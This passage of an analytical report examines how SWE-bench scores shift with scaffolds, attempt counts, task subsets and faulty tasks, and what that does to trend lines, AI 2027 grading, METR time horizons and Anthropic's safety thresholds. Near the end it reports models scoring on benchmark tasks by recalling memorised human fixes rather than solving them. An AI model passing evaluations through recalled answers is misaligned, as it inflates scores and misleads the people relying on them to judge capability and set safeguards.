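The scores of the two stronger models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, barely changed between scaffolds. None of GLM-5.3's differences was statistically significant. Kimi K3 had one significant difference, between Pi and OpenCode, but its p-value was 0.03, and one such result is not surprising among nine comparisons. Part of that difference came from a software conflict. Pi and OpenCode bring their own copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, and this made the grader crash in some tasks. Kimi K3 lost five tasks this way with Pi and two with OpenCode. Inkling did far too badly with Pi for luck to explain it.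 It solved 66 tasks with OpenCode that it failed with Pi, and 18 with Pi that it failed with OpenCode.

The team also calculated how much of the variation in individual passes and failures each factor explains. The task accounts for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. These shares understate the scaffold's importance because variance squares the differences. Average scores had a standard deviation of about 3.9 points across the models and 1.3 points across the scaffolds, so the scaffold's effect was about a third of the model's.

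The scaffold had a larger effect on token use for one of the strong models, Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million with all three scaffolds.

### Do better models need less from a scaffold?

The small spreads in points for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are weak evidence that scaffolds no longer matter for strong models. Both models solve over 95% of the tasks, so there is little room for any scaffold to raise their scores. Kimi K3 had 42% fewer failures in its best scaffold than in its worst, close to Inkling's 47%, while GLM-5.3 had 21% fewer. The percentages for the two strong models are uncertain because they had few failures.

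Harder tasks leave more room for the scaffold to affect the score. The Pro V2 team selected 51 tasks that several families of models had failed to solve. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in every scaffold, which suggests that its score depends little on the scaffold. Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45, and Inkling between 21 and 32. A sample of 51 tasks is too small to show whether the scaffold affects Kimi K3's score.

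The developers' scores on Verified are similarly ambiguous. The advantage of Anthropic's setup over the bare scaffold fell from 10.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 2.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But through the end of 2025, the setup consistently removed about a fifth to a quarter of the failures, so most of the early decline in points came from having fewer failures left to remove. The share removed was lower only for the two models from 2026, at 15% and 10%, and with an error of two points on each gap, this could be chance.

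Tests where scores are well below the ceiling give better evidence. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 on the original 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, using both Codex and Terminus-2, a scaffold with only a command line.

| Model | Terminus-2 (%) | Codex (%) | Gap (points) | Reduction in failures |
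|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 4.2 | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 14.7 | 23% |

The full model gained much less from Codex than the smaller ones did, and a ceiling effect can't explain this because it still failed about half the tasks. CAIS also found a gap of 25% for the older GPT-5, so the effect seems to have shrunk between generations as well as with model size. The scaffold also changes how the models compare with each other. The smallest model is 13.1 points behind the full one in Terminus-2 but only 2.6 points behind in Codex.

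Training is one possible reason for the pattern. A model with broad skills can probably work with whatever tools it has, while a small model may rely more on the tools its developer trained it with. Anthropic's models did not show the same need for a special scaffold in CAIS's tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched Anthropic's figure for it.

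The scaffolds have also become more alike. GPT-4's leap on Lite came from replacing a single answer with a system that could work in several steps. The three scaffolds in the Pro V2 experiment are all agent loops that can read files, edit them and run tests, so they offer different ways of doing the same things. When Verdent removed all the advanced tools from its own agent, leaving Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only bash and basic tools for reading, writing and editing, the Verified score hardly changed. Verdent sells that agent and had a commercial interest in the opposite result, which makes the finding more believable.

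The evidence suggests that strong models have come to depend less on the scaffold, at least among modern agent loops, but scores near the ceiling make the decline look larger than it is on Verified and Pro V2. Running 2026 models in the old retrieval setup and in Agentless, on tasks they still often fail, would show how much of the decline comes from the models and how much from scaffolds becoming more alike.

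## Which published trend lines mix different measurements, and in which direction do they err?

Charts of SWE-bench scores usually show a date, a model name and a percentage. The task set, number of attempts and scaffold appear in footnotes, if at all. Almost every step from one headline score to the next reflects a change in at least one of these, not just a change of model.

### Headline scores from 2023 to 2026

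The table lists prominent scores from Claude 2 to the latest results on Verified. Where Anthropic published both a selected score and a single-attempt score, the row gives the selected one, with the single-attempt score in brackets. The score for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the system card Anthropic released with the model, and the scores for the two Mythos models come from a June 2026 Anthropic system card.

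| Date | System | Score (%) | Tasks counted | Attempts | Scaffold | Changed since the row above, besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96 | Full, 2,294 | One | One response from retrieved files | – |
| Mar 2024 | Devin | 13.86 | Full, random 570 | One | Cognition's agent | Tasks, scaffold |
| Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2 | Verified, 500 | One selected from several | Agentless | Task set, attempts, scaffold |
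| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 | Verified, 500 | One | Anthropic's two tools | Attempts, scaffold |
| Dec 2024 | o3, before release | 71.7 | Verified, probably 477 | Not given | Not given | Tasks, probably scaffold |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.3 (63.7) | Verified, 489 | One selected from several | Anthropic's, with a planning tool | Tasks, scaffold, probably attempts |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.2 (72.7) | Verified, 500 | One selected from several | Anthropic's, without the planning tool | Tasks, scaffold |
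| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9 | Verified, 477 | Probably an average | OpenAI's, with an extra prompt | Tasks, attempts, scaffold |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0 (77.2) | Verified, 500 | One selected from several | Anthropic's, with a large thinking budget | Tasks, attempts, scaffold |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | Verified, 500 | Average of five | Anthropic's, without extended thinking | Attempts, thinking budget |
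| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 | Verified, 500 | One | mini-SWE-agent | Attempts, scaffold, thinking (same model) |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9 | Verified, 500 | Average of five | Anthropic's | Attempts, scaffold |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5 | Verified, 500 | Average of five | Anthropic's | None known |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97 | Verified, 500 | One | mini-SWE-agent, run by Vals AI | Attempts, scaffold |

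Of the thirteen steps in the table, only the one from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 has no known change besides the model. That step is 1.6 points, or eight tasks, which is too small to rule out luck.

A line drawn through these scores falls four times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may really have been weaker than o3, but changes in measurement explain the other three falls. GPT-5 appears 5.3 points worse than Claude Sonnet 4, but their single-attempt scores on all 500 tasks were 72.8% and 72.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 appears worse than Sonnet 4.5, but it scored 3.7 points higher when neither model's answers were selected from several attempts. The last fall, of 4.1 points, occurs because the SWE-bench team ran Opus 4.5 in a bare scaffold.

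A row can also combine results from two models. Anthropic gives 95% for Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with safeguards for public use, and notes that Fable 5's scores include cases where the safeguards passed the work to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

### Which way a change pushes the line

Suppose *S* is the score a model would get under fixed conditions and *b* is the number of points that a favourable setup adds. The published score is *S* + *b*, so the published growth between two dates is

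$$P_2-P_1=(S_2-S_1)+(b_2-b_1)$$

Parallel attempts, an easier task set, a better scaffold and the removal of hard tasks all boost scores. If the boost is the same at both dates, it cancels out. If only the later score has it, the trend line rises too fast, and if only the earlier score has it, the line understates the growth.

A boost that enters and later leaves makes the line too steep at first and then too flat, even though the total comes out right. This happens if a chart uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet's main single-attempt score from February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4's selected score from May and Claude Opus 4.5's single-attempt score from November:

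| Period in 2025 | Growth with Sonnet 4's selected score (points) | Growth with single attempts throughout (points) |
|---|---|---|
| February to May | 17.9 | 10.4 |
| May to November | 0.7 | 8.2 |
| Whole period | 18.6 | 18.6 |

The mixed line puts 96% of the growth in the first three months. Anyone looking at it in November would think that progress had stopped in May. With single attempts throughout, the second period accounts for 44% of the growth. (Claude 3.7 Sonnet's faulty tasks may account for up to 2.2 of the 10.4 points.)

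Comparing a Sonnet with an Opus, a different and usually larger line of models, does not cause this. Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% in single attempts in May, and Opus 4.5 scored 8.4 points higher in November. Anthropic ran both without extended thinking, which makes this one of the better-matched comparisons available. Thinking made little difference to Opus 4.5, which scored 80.6% when Anthropic gave it a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens.

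The same problem lasts longer in a chart that shows only record scores. If the chart includes selected scores, Sonnet 4.5's 82.0% from September 2025 is higher than every later score in the table until Mythos Preview's in April 2026.

The move from the full set to Verified is different because it raised scores, and every later Verified score includes that increase. Any trend line that starts on the full set and continues on Verified will therefore always overstate the growth since 2023, however many Verified scores are added.

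How much a developer's own setup raises a score also depends on the model. Opus 4.5 scored about four points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in Anthropic's own setup. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports 88.6% in its own setup, and Vals AI measured the same score in mini-SWE-agent.

### Stanford's AI Index

The best-known SWE-bench trend line has two data points. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives the best score as 4.4% at the end of 2023 and 71.7%, from OpenAI's o3, by early 2025. HAI's summary page, *2025 AI Index Report* (2025), presents this as a rise of 67.3 percentage points in a year.

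The index's trend line almost certainly uses Verified scores throughout, although the index introduces SWE-bench as the full set of 2,294 problems just before the scores. The line's 2023 figure, 4.4%, is exactly Claude 2's retrieval score on Verified, which the leaderboard backdates to 2023. The best 2023 score on the full set was 1.96%. Stanford HAI also labels its SWE-bench results as Verified scores.

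The number of tasks probably changed. No whole number of tasks out of 500 gives o3's score of 71.7%, but 342 out of 477 does, and OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had "historically" reported on 477 tasks. This isn't proof, because an average of several runs on 500 tasks could also give 71.7%. If o3 solved 342 of 477, its score on the full 500 was between 68.4% and 73.0%, which would change the 67.3-point rise by at most 3.3 points.

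The change of scaffold matters much more. Stanford HAI does not describe o3's scaffold, but OpenAI's models were running in agent systems by then, while Claude 2 had only retrieval. GPT-4, released in 2023, gives some idea of the effect. It scored 2.8% on Verified with retrieval and 22.4% with SWE-agent in 2024. Starting the line at 22.4% would cut the rise from 67.3 points to 49.3, which suggests that about 18 points, or a quarter of the rise, came from better software around models of the kind that already existed in 2023. The SWE-agent run may have used a newer version of GPT-4, in which case the scaffold's share was somewhat smaller.

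The line is a fair comparison of whole systems, but it rises too fast as a measure of models. The index's highlights refer to what "AI systems" could solve, but the body of the chapter attributes both scores to the best "model", as does Utility Dive, a trade publication that repeated the figures.

o3's date creates a further problem. OpenAI announced the model in December 2024 but was still giving it to outside researchers for safety testing. The version it released in 2025 scored 69.1% on the same 477 tasks. The next-best system in Stanford HAI's chart had 64.6%, so about seven points of the rise depend on counting a model that the public could not yet use.

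The following year's edition seems to have used a different starting point. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows Verified performance rising from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. The baseline can't exceed 100% of tasks solved, so the 2024 score was at most about 60%, which rules out o3's 71.7%. If the best 2025 score was about 81% and nearly matched the baseline, the 2024 score was probably close to 50%, near Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49%. The 2026 edition would then show a gain of roughly 30 points during 2025, while starting from the 2025 edition's figure for 2024 would give a gain of only about nine.

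The 2026 edition also has a bar chart of current scores, led by Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8%. These scores come from the bash-only track run by SWE-bench, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous edition. The top score rises 5.1 points between the two editions' charts, from 71.7% to 76.8%. With Anthropic's own score of 80.9% for the same model, the rise is 9.2 points. Dropping the favourable scaffold therefore removes nearly half of the growth.

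### GPT-4.1's gain over GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported a score of 54.6%, 21.4 points above GPT-4o's 33.2%. A footnote about 23 omitted tasks applies to every model in the comparison, so both scores should be based on 477 tasks, though there is good reason to doubt that GPT-4o's is.

OpenAI had already published a score of exactly 33.2% for GPT-4o in August 2024, when it solved 166 of all 500 tasks with Agentless. No whole number of tasks out of 477 rounds to 33.2%, since 158 gives 33.1% and 159 gives 33.3%. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI reused the old score.

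The model's version is evidence against this. OpenAI labels the baseline as the 20 November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which it cannot have tested in August. If the label is right, OpenAI ran a new test, presumably averaging several runs, and happened to match the old score to a tenth of a point. The chance of such a match is one or two in a hundred, even if the two versions were equally good. It is more likely that OpenAI reused the old score and mislabelled it, but the announcement doesn't name the baseline's scaffold, and no other evidence settles the question.

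If the baseline did use 500 tasks, the gain on the full set was between 18.9 and 23.5 points. The lower figure uses OpenAI's own conservative score for GPT-4.1 on 500 tasks, 52.1%. The higher figure assumes GPT-4.1 would have solved all 23 of the missing tasks.

The scaffold could matter far more, though the direction of its effect is unclear. OpenAI described GPT-4.1's setup separately and warned that scores depend heavily on the prompts and tools. o3-mini's score rose by 22 points when OpenAI moved it from Agentless to its internal tools, slightly more than GPT-4.1's whole gain over GPT-4o. But GPT-4o scored ten points lower in SWE-agent than in Agentless, so a weaker model might not have gained anything from better tools. And if GPT-4.1's score is an average of single attempts, it lacks the boost that Agentless's parallel sampling gave earlier scores, which would offset some of any gain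 from a better scaffold.

GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4o varied across the announcement's other coding results. On SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, GPT-4.1 earned 35.1% of the available money and GPT-4o earned 32.6%. On a set of exercises from the coding tool Aider, where models rewrite whole files, GPT-4.1 scored 51.6% and GPT-4o scored 30.7%. GPT-4.1 clearly did better on some tasks, but the 21.4-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is not a reliable measure of the difference between the models.

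The same announcement is also inconsistent about GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4.5. The lead is 26.6 points in the text, but the results table lists GPT-4.5 at 38.0%, which makes it 16.6 points. Either someone mistyped a digit or the text uses a different GPT-4.5 score of 28.0%. Anyone who calculates GPT-4.5's score from the stated lead would plot it ten points too low.

### Did progress slow in late 2025?

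In February 2026 OpenAI wrote that progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It did not name the models, but the figures match GPT-5's score from August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5's from November. GPT-5's score covers 477 tasks, while Opus 4.5's covers 500.

The gain changes with the starting score, and also depends on whether the line follows the whole industry or only OpenAI:

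| Score in August 2025 | Later score | Gain (points) | Same 500 tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 74.9% | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9% | 6.0 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 74.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9% | 6.4 | Yes |
| GPT-5 rescored, 72.8% | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9% | 8.1 | Yes |
| GPT-5, 74.9% | GPT-5.2, 80.0% | 5.1 | No |
| GPT-5 rescored, 72.8% | GPT-5.2, 80.0% | 7.2 | Yes |

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best published score on the complete set in August, so a trend line of records across all companies should start there rather than at GPT-5's 72.8%. From that starting point, the record rose 6.4 points. OpenAI's statement understates this gain by only 0.4 points.

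The error is larger for OpenAI's own models. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 is 5.1 points using GPT-5's original score and 7.2 points, about 40% more, using its rescored figure. The restored tasks may not explain all of the 2.1-point difference.

Correcting for the 23 missing tasks does not settle whether progress slowed, because the choice of starting model matters more here. In Anthropic's single-attempt scores on 500 tasks, the best result rose by 12.2 points between February and August 2025, from 62.3% to 74.5%, and by about half as much in the next six months. By those scores, OpenAI was right that progress slowed. But OpenAI's own results started higher and rose by only 3.2 points in eight months, from o3's 71.7% in December 2024 to GPT-5's 74.9% in August 2025, so the six months that followed look like an acceleration.

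The apparent plateau did not last. Less than two months after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Mythos Preview, 13 points above Opus 4.5.

Memorised answers may also have raised scores, an effect not shown in the table. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in at least one of them the model's reasoning drew on its knowledge of a later Django release. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the whole six-month gain. Subtracting them all from the gain could overcorrect, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks for the same reason. But if newer models remember more of the benchmark, the trend line would rise too fast even if the tasks, attempts and scaffold stayed the same.

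### The same error near the ceiling

GPT-5's two scores, 74.9% and 72.8%, differ by 2.1 points. Dropping from the higher score to the lower raises the failure rate from 25.1% to 27.2%, an increase of 8%. The same drop would matter much more for a model at 97%, where it would raise the failure rate from 3.0% to 5.1%, an increase of 70%.

Log-odds put both cases on one scale. For a score *p*, written as a fraction,

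$$L=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

GPT-5's two scores are 2.1 points apart, a difference of 0.11 in log-odds. The same gap between 94.9% and 97% is a difference of 0.55, about five times as much. The best score rose from 74.5% to 80.9% in 2025, a gain of 0.37. A 2.1-point error was therefore less than a third of that gain when scores were near 75%, but at 97% it would exceed the whole gain.

This applies to changes that add or remove a fixed number of tasks, as when a few tests don't run on one company's machines. Parallel sampling and better scaffolds tend to remove a share of the failures instead. Removing a fifth of the failures adds 5 points to a score of 75% but only 0.6 points to a score of 97%. In log-odds the two gains are similar, at 0.29 and 0.23.

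Log-odds magnify luck as well as progress. The standard error of a score on 500 tasks is about 0.10 in log-odds near 75% and 0.26 at 97%, where the model fails only 15 tasks. Using log-odds also assumes that 100% is reachable. If the 82 or so tasks that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Mythos 5 scored well above that, so it must have solved at least 59 of them, but some may still be impossible without a lucky guess or a memorized answer.

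Comparisons between scores this high are fragile. The last step in the table, from Mythos 5's 95.5% to Opus 5's 97%, is a gain of 0.42 in log-odds, more than the record gained in the second half of 2025. But the gain is only seven or eight tasks, and different organisations measured the two scores in different scaffolds. A few tests that ran on one set of machines but not the other could account for all of it.

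## What do the changes do to forecasts and safety thresholds?

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research by 2027. They forecast that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives 72% as the starting score and 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, as the best score achieved in time. It calls this progress surprisingly slow. The gain was 2.5 points, less than a fifth of the 13 forecast.

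The 72% is probably rounded from the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for o3 before its release, so the 2.5-point gain comes from comparing two companies' setups as well as two models.

"Mid-2025" was also ambiguous. In July 2025, wingspan (2025), in *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, put the best score at 75%, up from about 65% when the scenario came out, and concluded that agents were behind the scenario's schedule. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that he had meant the end of August, but agreed that the results should nudge people towards slightly longer timelines.

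### Should a parallel-sampling score count?

Counting Claude Sonnet 4's 80.2%, which was achieved by selecting from parallel attempts, reduces the forecast's error from 10.5 points to 4.8. The choice also affects the starting score, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had scores with and without such selection when the scenario appeared.

| Scores used | Start (%) | Best by end of August 2025 (%) | Short of 85% (points) | Share of the forecast gain |
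|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's grading | 72 | 74.5 | 10.5 | 19% |
| Anthropic's single attempts | 62.3 | 74.5 | 10.5 | 54% |
| Anthropic's selected scores | 70.3 | 80.2 | 4.8 | 67% |
| Single attempt first, selected score later | 62.3 | 80.2 | 4.8 | 79% |

The middle two rows are the fairest measures of pace because each uses the same kind of score at both ends. They suggest that progress was between half and two thirds as fast as the forecast, much faster than the official grading implies. A commenter on wingspan's post calculated that a straight line through Anthropic's single-attempt scores from June 2024 to May 2025 would have reached about 83% by the end of August. The forecast was therefore only slightly more aggressive than the existing trend, which then slowed.

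*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, took the most generous view. It counted Claude Sonnet 4.5's selected score of 82%, published on 29 September, and judged the forecast three points off and one month late. The post argued that a benchmark measures capability, not cost, and that a year earlier such a score was not possible at any price.

A commenter objected that Anthropic had not disclosed how many attempts it used, so the system might cost more than a human programmer, and that the scoring model might work less well on projects outside the benchmark. The commenter added that even if selected scores count, they had risen by only 1.8 points in the four months since Sonnet 4, a rate that put 85% nearly seven months away.

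Both sides have a point. A selected score can show that some system reached 85%, but the AI Futures Project used the forecast to measure the pace of progress.

Single-attempt scores had passed 85% by April 2026, when Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. The scenario, published a year earlier, had forecast that reaching 85% would take five months.

SWE-bench has a limited effect on the overall grade. The AI Futures Project estimates that quantitative progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, based on 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. Raising the SWE-bench result from 19% to 67% would add about three percentage points to a simple average of the 15 results.

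### What forecasting questions count

AI Digest's AI 2025 Forecasting Survey asked forecasters to predict the best SWE-bench Verified score by the end of 2025. A matching question on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, used AI Digest as its source. Its rule allows any AI system that "operates within realistic deployment constraints and doesn't have unfair advantages over human baseliners".

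That wording leaves room for argument about Anthropic's selected scores, because customers could not buy the setup behind them.

Survey respondents predicted 88%, and the AI Futures Project gives the actual result as 81%. This matches the 80.9% that Claude Opus 4.5 averaged over single attempts, not Sonnet 4.5's 82.0%, which relied on selecting among several attempts. The choice of score made little difference to this comparison, and both scores fall in the market's 75–85% bracket, which traders at one point gave a 59% chance.

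A target that allows fewer failures is more sensitive to which tasks are included. Another Manifold question, *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher*, describes Verified as a 500-task set, so a system can fail at most 25 tasks. A system that solved 454 of OpenAI's 477 tasks would score 95.2% on that subset, but only 90.8% on the full set if it failed the other 23. Anthropic's 95.5% for Mythos 5 in June 2026 covers all 500 tasks and exceeds the threshold by two or three tasks.

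### From scores to task lengths

Some forecasters convert benchmark results into human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's version of this, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. For a model with horizon *h* and a task that takes people time *t*, the chance of success is

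$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\log h-\log t)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

METR timed skilled contractors on most of its own 170 tasks. For Verified, it used the time estimates that OpenAI's annotators had made, together with reported results for models from late 2023 through 2024. The doubling time of the horizon depended heavily on the tasks:

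| Tasks and models | Doubling time (days) | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, late 2023 through 2024 | about 70 | ×37 |
| METR's tasks, 2024 models | 143 | ×6 |
| METR's tasks, 2019–2025 models | 207 | ×3.4 |

A model with a one-hour horizon would reach 37 hours within a year on the Verified trend, but only about six hours on METR's trend for 2024 models.

Kwa and colleagues think the time estimates explain at least part of the gap. Annotators estimated how long the work would take an engineer with a few hours' familiarity with the code, but METR's contractors did not have that familiarity. On a set of METR's own code changes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

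If every task's time increased by the same factor, all the horizons would rise by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. But METR found that the annotators underestimated contractors' times most on the easiest tasks. Suppose contractors need 45 minutes for tasks that annotators put at 15, and both put the longer tasks at two hours. A model whose horizon moves from the short tasks to the long ones gains three doublings by the annotators' times but only 1.4 by the contractors', so progress looks more than twice as fast with the annotators' times.

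A change of scaffold can also make a model's measured time horizon longer. METR found that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are roughly a fifth as long as those it completes 50% of the time, which implies that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6. Moving from Agentless to OpenAI's internal tools raised o3-mini's score from 39% to 61%, an increase of 0.89 in log-odds. If the same slope applies to Verified, this change of scaffold is equivalent to about 1.5 doublings of task length, or seven months of progress on the trend of one doubling every 143 days.

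Later work gives another reason to distrust fast doublings on short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. It found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Verified consists mostly of tasks estimated at under an hour, so the early part of its trend probably passes through this 2-to-30-minute range.

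METR has since extended its method to other benchmarks. *BRIDGE* (2026) objects that these extensions still depend on rules of thumb for each benchmark and strong assumptions about its tasks. A horizon calculated from Verified also counts passing changes as successes even if maintainers would reject them. In March 2026, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of passing changes.

The AI Futures Project now follows METR's horizons closely. It found that the 80% horizon for coding was growing at 1.04 times the pace projected by a central version of its scenario, even though SWE-bench scores had fallen behind. Against the steeper curve it originally published, which contained an error, the horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the projected pace.

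### Anthropic's hard subset

Safety teams use Verified to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties security measures to what the company's models can do, including whether one could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic considered this ruled out if the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take 2 to 8 hours.

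One test used a "hard subset" of Verified, the 42 "valid" tasks estimated to take more than an hour. The threshold was an average success rate above 50% over 10 runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved an average of 9.65 tasks over 20 attempts.

For the Claude 4 models in May 2025, Anthropic kept the same tasks, runs and threshold but treated the ability to do 2-to-8-hour tasks as a "checkpoint". It aimed to meet, or nearly meet, its stricter ASL-3 security standard by the time a model reached that checkpoint.

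The subset grew to 45 tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* that September, which raised the threshold from 21 tasks to 22.5. One line in the card still lists 42 problems. Verified has 45 tasks with estimates above an hour, so the enlarged subset should include all of them. The word "valid" suggests that the three tasks missing from the original 42 had faults at first, though Anthropic may instead have left out the few longest tasks. The subset's latest known use was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

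| Model | Average solved | Success rate (%) | Rate if selection removed a fifth of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.65 of 42 | 23.0 | 38.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7 | 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.7 of 45 | 48.2 | 58.6 |

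Each of the 45 tasks is worth 2.2 points, so small changes to the list can affect whether a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.6 remained below the threshold, which it missed by 0.8 of a task. The model would have crossed it on the original 42-task subset if it solved fewer than 0.7 of the three added tasks on average, a success rate below about 23%. If it solved none of them, its score on that subset would be 21.7 of 42, or 51.7%. If it solved them at its usual rate, its score would still be 48.2%.

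The three added tasks also make it hard to compare Opus 4.1 with Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1's score on 45 tasks could be from 40.9% to 47.6%, depending on how many of the three it would have solved. Sonnet 4.5's 45.3% is inside that range, so the results don't show which model did better.

If the 45 tasks are a sample of the long software tasks that Anthropic cares about, chance also affects the score. The standard error of a score near 50% is 7.5 points if the model solves some tasks every time and the others never, since repeating the runs then adds no information. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task, averaging ten runs lowers the standard error to 2.4 points. Sonnet 4.6 was 1.8 points below the threshold, less than one standard error in either case.

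Anthropic's security measures did not depend on the last task. By May 2025, both Claude 4 models had passed the other checkpoint test, a METR task about removing near-duplicate lines from a file. By the time of the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic thought its models were arguably at the checkpoint, and it had adopted the ASL-3 standard. With Sonnet 4.6, it described a "gray zone" around the higher threshold of automating an entry-level researcher, where it was difficult to clearly rule out that a model had crossed it. Anthropic already had the safeguards required for that threshold in place.

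### A threshold and a trend line need different scores

A safety threshold is about the most that someone could get a model to do. Anthropic refined its prompts after studying failures and gave the models tools and forms of external memory, but it averaged separate runs to score the hard subset. The last column of the table shows what selecting among parallel attempts might have added if it removed a fifth of the failures, which is about the low end of its effect on the whole benchmark. Under that assumption, Opus 4 would have crossed the threshold in May 2025.

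That estimate may be too high, because when a model rarely solves a hard task, the selection rule has few correct patches to choose from. Anthropic's requirement that a model "reliably" complete most of the tasks is also a reason to average across attempts. But a system that selects among its own attempts can also be reliable, and a developer or attacker with enough money could build one. A rule-out based only on single attempts therefore needs a margin for such systems.

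Faulty tasks create a similar problem. If hidden tests made 10 of the 45 tasks impossible, a model would have to solve 22.5 of the remaining 35, or 64%, to reach a nominal threshold of 50%. An assessor should therefore repair or remove such tasks, even if the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. For a trend line, it is better to keep the same tasks throughout or to rescore the older models whenever the list changes.

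OpenAI also used its 477-task subset in system cards to help assess model autonomy. Restoring the missing tasks could have lowered o3-mini's 61% score by at most 2.8 points, while using the Agentless scaffold lowered it by 22 points, to 39%. The 61% is the better measure of what o3-mini could do, but the 39% is the one to compare with o1's score.

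## Did the move to SWE-bench Pro give a stable series?

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended that other developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. By autumn, researchers had made at least three revised versions of Pro. One model scored 29 points higher on the most heavily repaired version than on the original.

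### Why OpenAI gave up on Verified

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for its audit by running o3 on Verified 64 times. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% were faulty: 35.5% had tests that required one particular implementation, 18.8% had tests that checked for something not mentioned in the issue, and 5.1% had other problems.

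The issue in pylint-4551 is a request for a diagram tool to use Python's type hints. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a function that was introduced in the human fix and isn't mentioned in the issue. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test runs. The benchmark's original filters were meant to remove such tasks, but they missed this one. In sympy-18199, the human fix dealt with three bug reports. The model is given only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

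The sample consisted of tasks that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks are sound, about 16% of Verified is faulty.

OpenAI's other reason was that the answers had been in models' training data. It used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns to elicit the details. Each model reproduced the human fix, or exact details of the issue, for some tasks. Given only the ID of the Django username task, Gemini reproduced the bug report and the corrected pattern, including the line numbers. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment that the human fix to an astropy task had deleted.

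These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points this added to their scores. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so a small gain near the top of Verified could come from better programming or from recalling more answers.

### How far do faulty tasks hold scores down?

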